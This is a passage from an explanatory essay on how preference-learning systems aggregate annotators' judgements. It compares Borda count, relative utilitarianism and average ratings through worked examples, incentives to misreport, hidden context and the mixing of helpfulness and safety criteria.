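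The dependence on other options is a more serious objection in preference learning than in elections. Maskin's argument assumes that an outsider can't tell the options apart in advance, but near-duplicate answers break this assumption. If two near-duplicates of $z$ fall between $x$ and $y$ in someone's ranking, they add two places to the gap but no evidence of a stronger preference.

Borda count tends to favour compromises, which critics describe as rewarding blandness. This tendency is easier to defend when everyone has to live with the same outcome, as in an election or a safety policy for all users. When someone asks a chatbot for a poem, nobody else has to read it, so there is less reason to choose one that everybody finds tolerable.

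All these axioms also describe exactly calculated Borda counts. A Bradley-Terry fit whose options share parameters can contradict even a unanimous preference, as Ge and colleagues showed for linear reward models. A developer therefore can't assume that a trained reward model has the properties Young and Maskin proved.

### Rescaling everyone to the same range

*Relative utilitarianism* is a middle position, which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended with axioms in 1999. It gives each person's favourite option a value of 1 and their least favourite a value of 0, and places the others in proportion:

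$$\tilde u(a,z)=\frac{u(a,z)-\min_b u(b,z)}{\max_b u(b,z)-\min_b u(b,z)}.$$

It then ranks options by the average of $\tilde u$. This removes differences in how people use a scale but keeps information about how strongly each person feels about one option relative to the others. The table shows the results for the grant example and for the earlier example in which 60% of people get a large payoff from $a$.

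| Example | Expected utility | Relative utilitarianism | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Explain, link, leave out | Leave out, link, explain | Leave out, link, explain |
| Three options, large payoff of 10 | $a, b, c$ | $a, b, c$ | $b, a, c$ |
| Three options, large payoff of 4 | $b, a, c$ | $b, a, c$ | $b, a, c$ |

In the three-option example, people's ranges are not too different, and the relative sizes of their own gains decide the result. Relative utilitarianism can use this information, but Borda count can't. In the grant example, rescaling removes the difference in stakes between the two groups, as standardising their ratings did.

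Setting everyone's range to 1 is fair only if the ranges differ because people use numbers differently. With only two options, each person's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so relative utilitarianism becomes majority rule.

The ranking still depends on which options are available, though in a different way from Borda count. Adding a near-copy of an existing option has almost no effect, because it hardly changes anyone's best or worst option, but adding a single very bad option can have a large effect. Suppose we add an answer to the grant example that is worth −9 to high-income students and 0 to low-income ones. After rescaling, high-income students' scores for the other three answers are almost equally high. The rescaled averages become 0.91 for explaining the grant, 0.88 for the link and 0.80 for leaving it out, which reverses the original order. The Borda order of the three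 doesn't change.

Relative utilitarianism also needs more information than ordinary comparisons provide. The developer has to know where each person's middle options lie between their best and worst, which usually means collecting several ratings from the same person.

### Incentives to misreport

Both methods give people reasons to lie if they care about the result. With average ratings, the obvious way is to exaggerate. Suppose students rate explaining the grant on a scale from −10 to 10, and leaving it out counts as 0. If just over one in six high-income students report −10 instead of −1, the average falls below zero and leaving the grant out wins. They can do this without knowing how anyone else will vote. If everybody exaggerates, each rating shows only which side a person is on, and the average follows the majority.

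Maskin considers this a strong argument against cardinal methods, because the incentive to lie exists even with two options. Borda count gives no reason to lie in that case, since voting against your favourite can only hurt it. With three or more options, people can gain under Borda count by ranking a strong rival last. Suppose 48% of people rank three options $x,y,z$, 47% rank them $y,x,z$, and 5% rank them $z,x,y$. The table shows the points per 100 people.

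| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 248 | 242 | 110 |
| The 47% put $x$ last | 201 | 242 | 157 |
| The 48% also put $y$ last | 201 | 194 | 205 |

The supporters of $y$ can make it win by ranking $x$ last. If the supporters of $x$ respond by ranking $y$ last, $z$ wins, even though 95% of people honestly consider it the worst option.

This also weakens Maskin's defence of Borda count. A person who ranks $x$ first, $z$ second and $y$ last may strongly prefer $x$ to $y$, or may actually prefer $y$ to $z$ and be lying to stop $y$ from winning. The ranking is the same in both cases. In pairwise data, an annotator with this motive would lie when choosing between $y$ and $z$, but has no reason to lie when their favourite is one of the two options.

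Lying successfully is harder with Borda count than with ratings, because an annotator has to guess which rival is a threat and then see it paired with a weaker option. But no method removes the problem. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, covers the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that with three or more possible winners, every non-dictatorial rule for choosing a winner from people's rankings sometimes rewards misreporting. The risk probably matters most when voters have a stake in the outcome, as a company does on a public leaderboard. A paid annotator who judges a few random pairs has little to gain by lying.

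### Judging by the source of hidden context

Ranking by expected utility is more defensible when the hidden context is a fact about the world that affects the same person. Suppose a user asks an assistant about a symptom. In 95% of cases the cause is harmless, and advice to rest at home is 1 unit better than advice to see a doctor because it saves a trip. In the other 5%, the illness is serious and advice to rest is 100 units worse. The average difference is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, so the assistant should recommend seeing a doctor. But if the annotators know each patient's diagnosis, advice to rest wins 95% of comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model ranks it first.

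The user could have any of these diagnoses, so all the utilities belong to one person and the usual objection to comparing utilities between people doesn't apply. Comparisons would also work if the annotators knew only what the user knows, because they would weigh the small chance of serious illness and choose the advice to see a doctor. A developer who has to use comparisons should therefore hide from annotators any facts the user won't have when asking.

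If the hidden context is judgement error, there is a true value to recover, and the averages matter only as estimates of it. When errors are similar across options, both methods recover the right order with enough data, so the choice depends on which is less sensitive to bad data. Suppose ten people think one answer deserves 70 out of 100 and another deserves 65, but one of them enters 0 for the first answer by mistake. Its average falls to 63, and it ranks second. In a pairwise comparison, the same mistake changes only one vote out of ten, so Borda count is safer here, as is the median rating. Ratings may still be better if some answers are much harder to judge than others, because unequal noise can distort Borda counts even with unlimited data. Neither method corrects a mistake that all annotators make, such as trusting a confident answer that is wrong.

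When people have different needs or values, choosing a method is an ethical decision. Shirali and colleagues call it a social and policy question, even though they favour the average, and they warn against treating a system trained this way as a true representation of what the public wants. The case for expected utility is strongest when the stakes are large and we can compare them reasonably well, as with money, health or access to education. In the grant example, if we refuse to compare the students' gains and losses, we still make a decision that favours richer students. Borda count is easier to defend for matters of taste, where nobody has much to lose and we have no good way to tell whose preference is stronger.

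Some preferences may not deserve to count at all. Stanford distinguishes private preferences, about what the person holding them receives, from "nosy" ones, about what others receive. High-income students might dislike the grant explanation because it makes their own answers longer, or because they don't want poorer students to apply. Both averages treat the two reasons alike. But some nosy preferences are reasonable, such as not wanting strangers to get instructions for building a bomb, so a developer can't ignore them all.

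A developer who wants broad agreement has another option. Community Notes, which adds context written by users to posts on the social network X, estimates how good a note is after accounting for raters' political views. Its model of the rating that person $i$ gives to note $j$ is

$$\text{rating}_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+p_i\cdot q_j+\text{error},$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $\alpha_i$ is how generous the rater is, and $p_i\cdot q_j$ is how well the note matches their views. The system publishes a note if the remaining quality term $\beta_j$ is high enough, which usually requires support from people who tend to disagree. This stops a large group from winning by numbers alone. It could also reject the grant explanation if richer students consistently disliked it, so it is a poor way to protect a minority with a special need.

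Neither average is a good target when annotators used different criteria, such as helpfulness and safety, because the ranking then depends on how many labels the developer collected for each criterion. Suppose a harmful answer is more helpful than a refusal, and every annotator applies their assigned criterion correctly. If 55% of the comparisons are about helpfulness, the harmful answer wins 55% of the time and ranks first, but if only 45% are, the refusal ranks first.

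Ratings can record that the harm is much worse than the loss of helpfulness, but averaging them can still favor the harmful answer. If that answer scores 4 points higher on helpfulness and 100 points lower on safety, it has the higher average when more than about 96% of the ratings concern helpfulness. A better approach is to record which criterion each annotator used, train a separate score for each criterion, and choose the most helpful answer among those that meet a minimum standard of safety. Stanford points out that a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk, so the developer can't set that standard by looking at safety alone.
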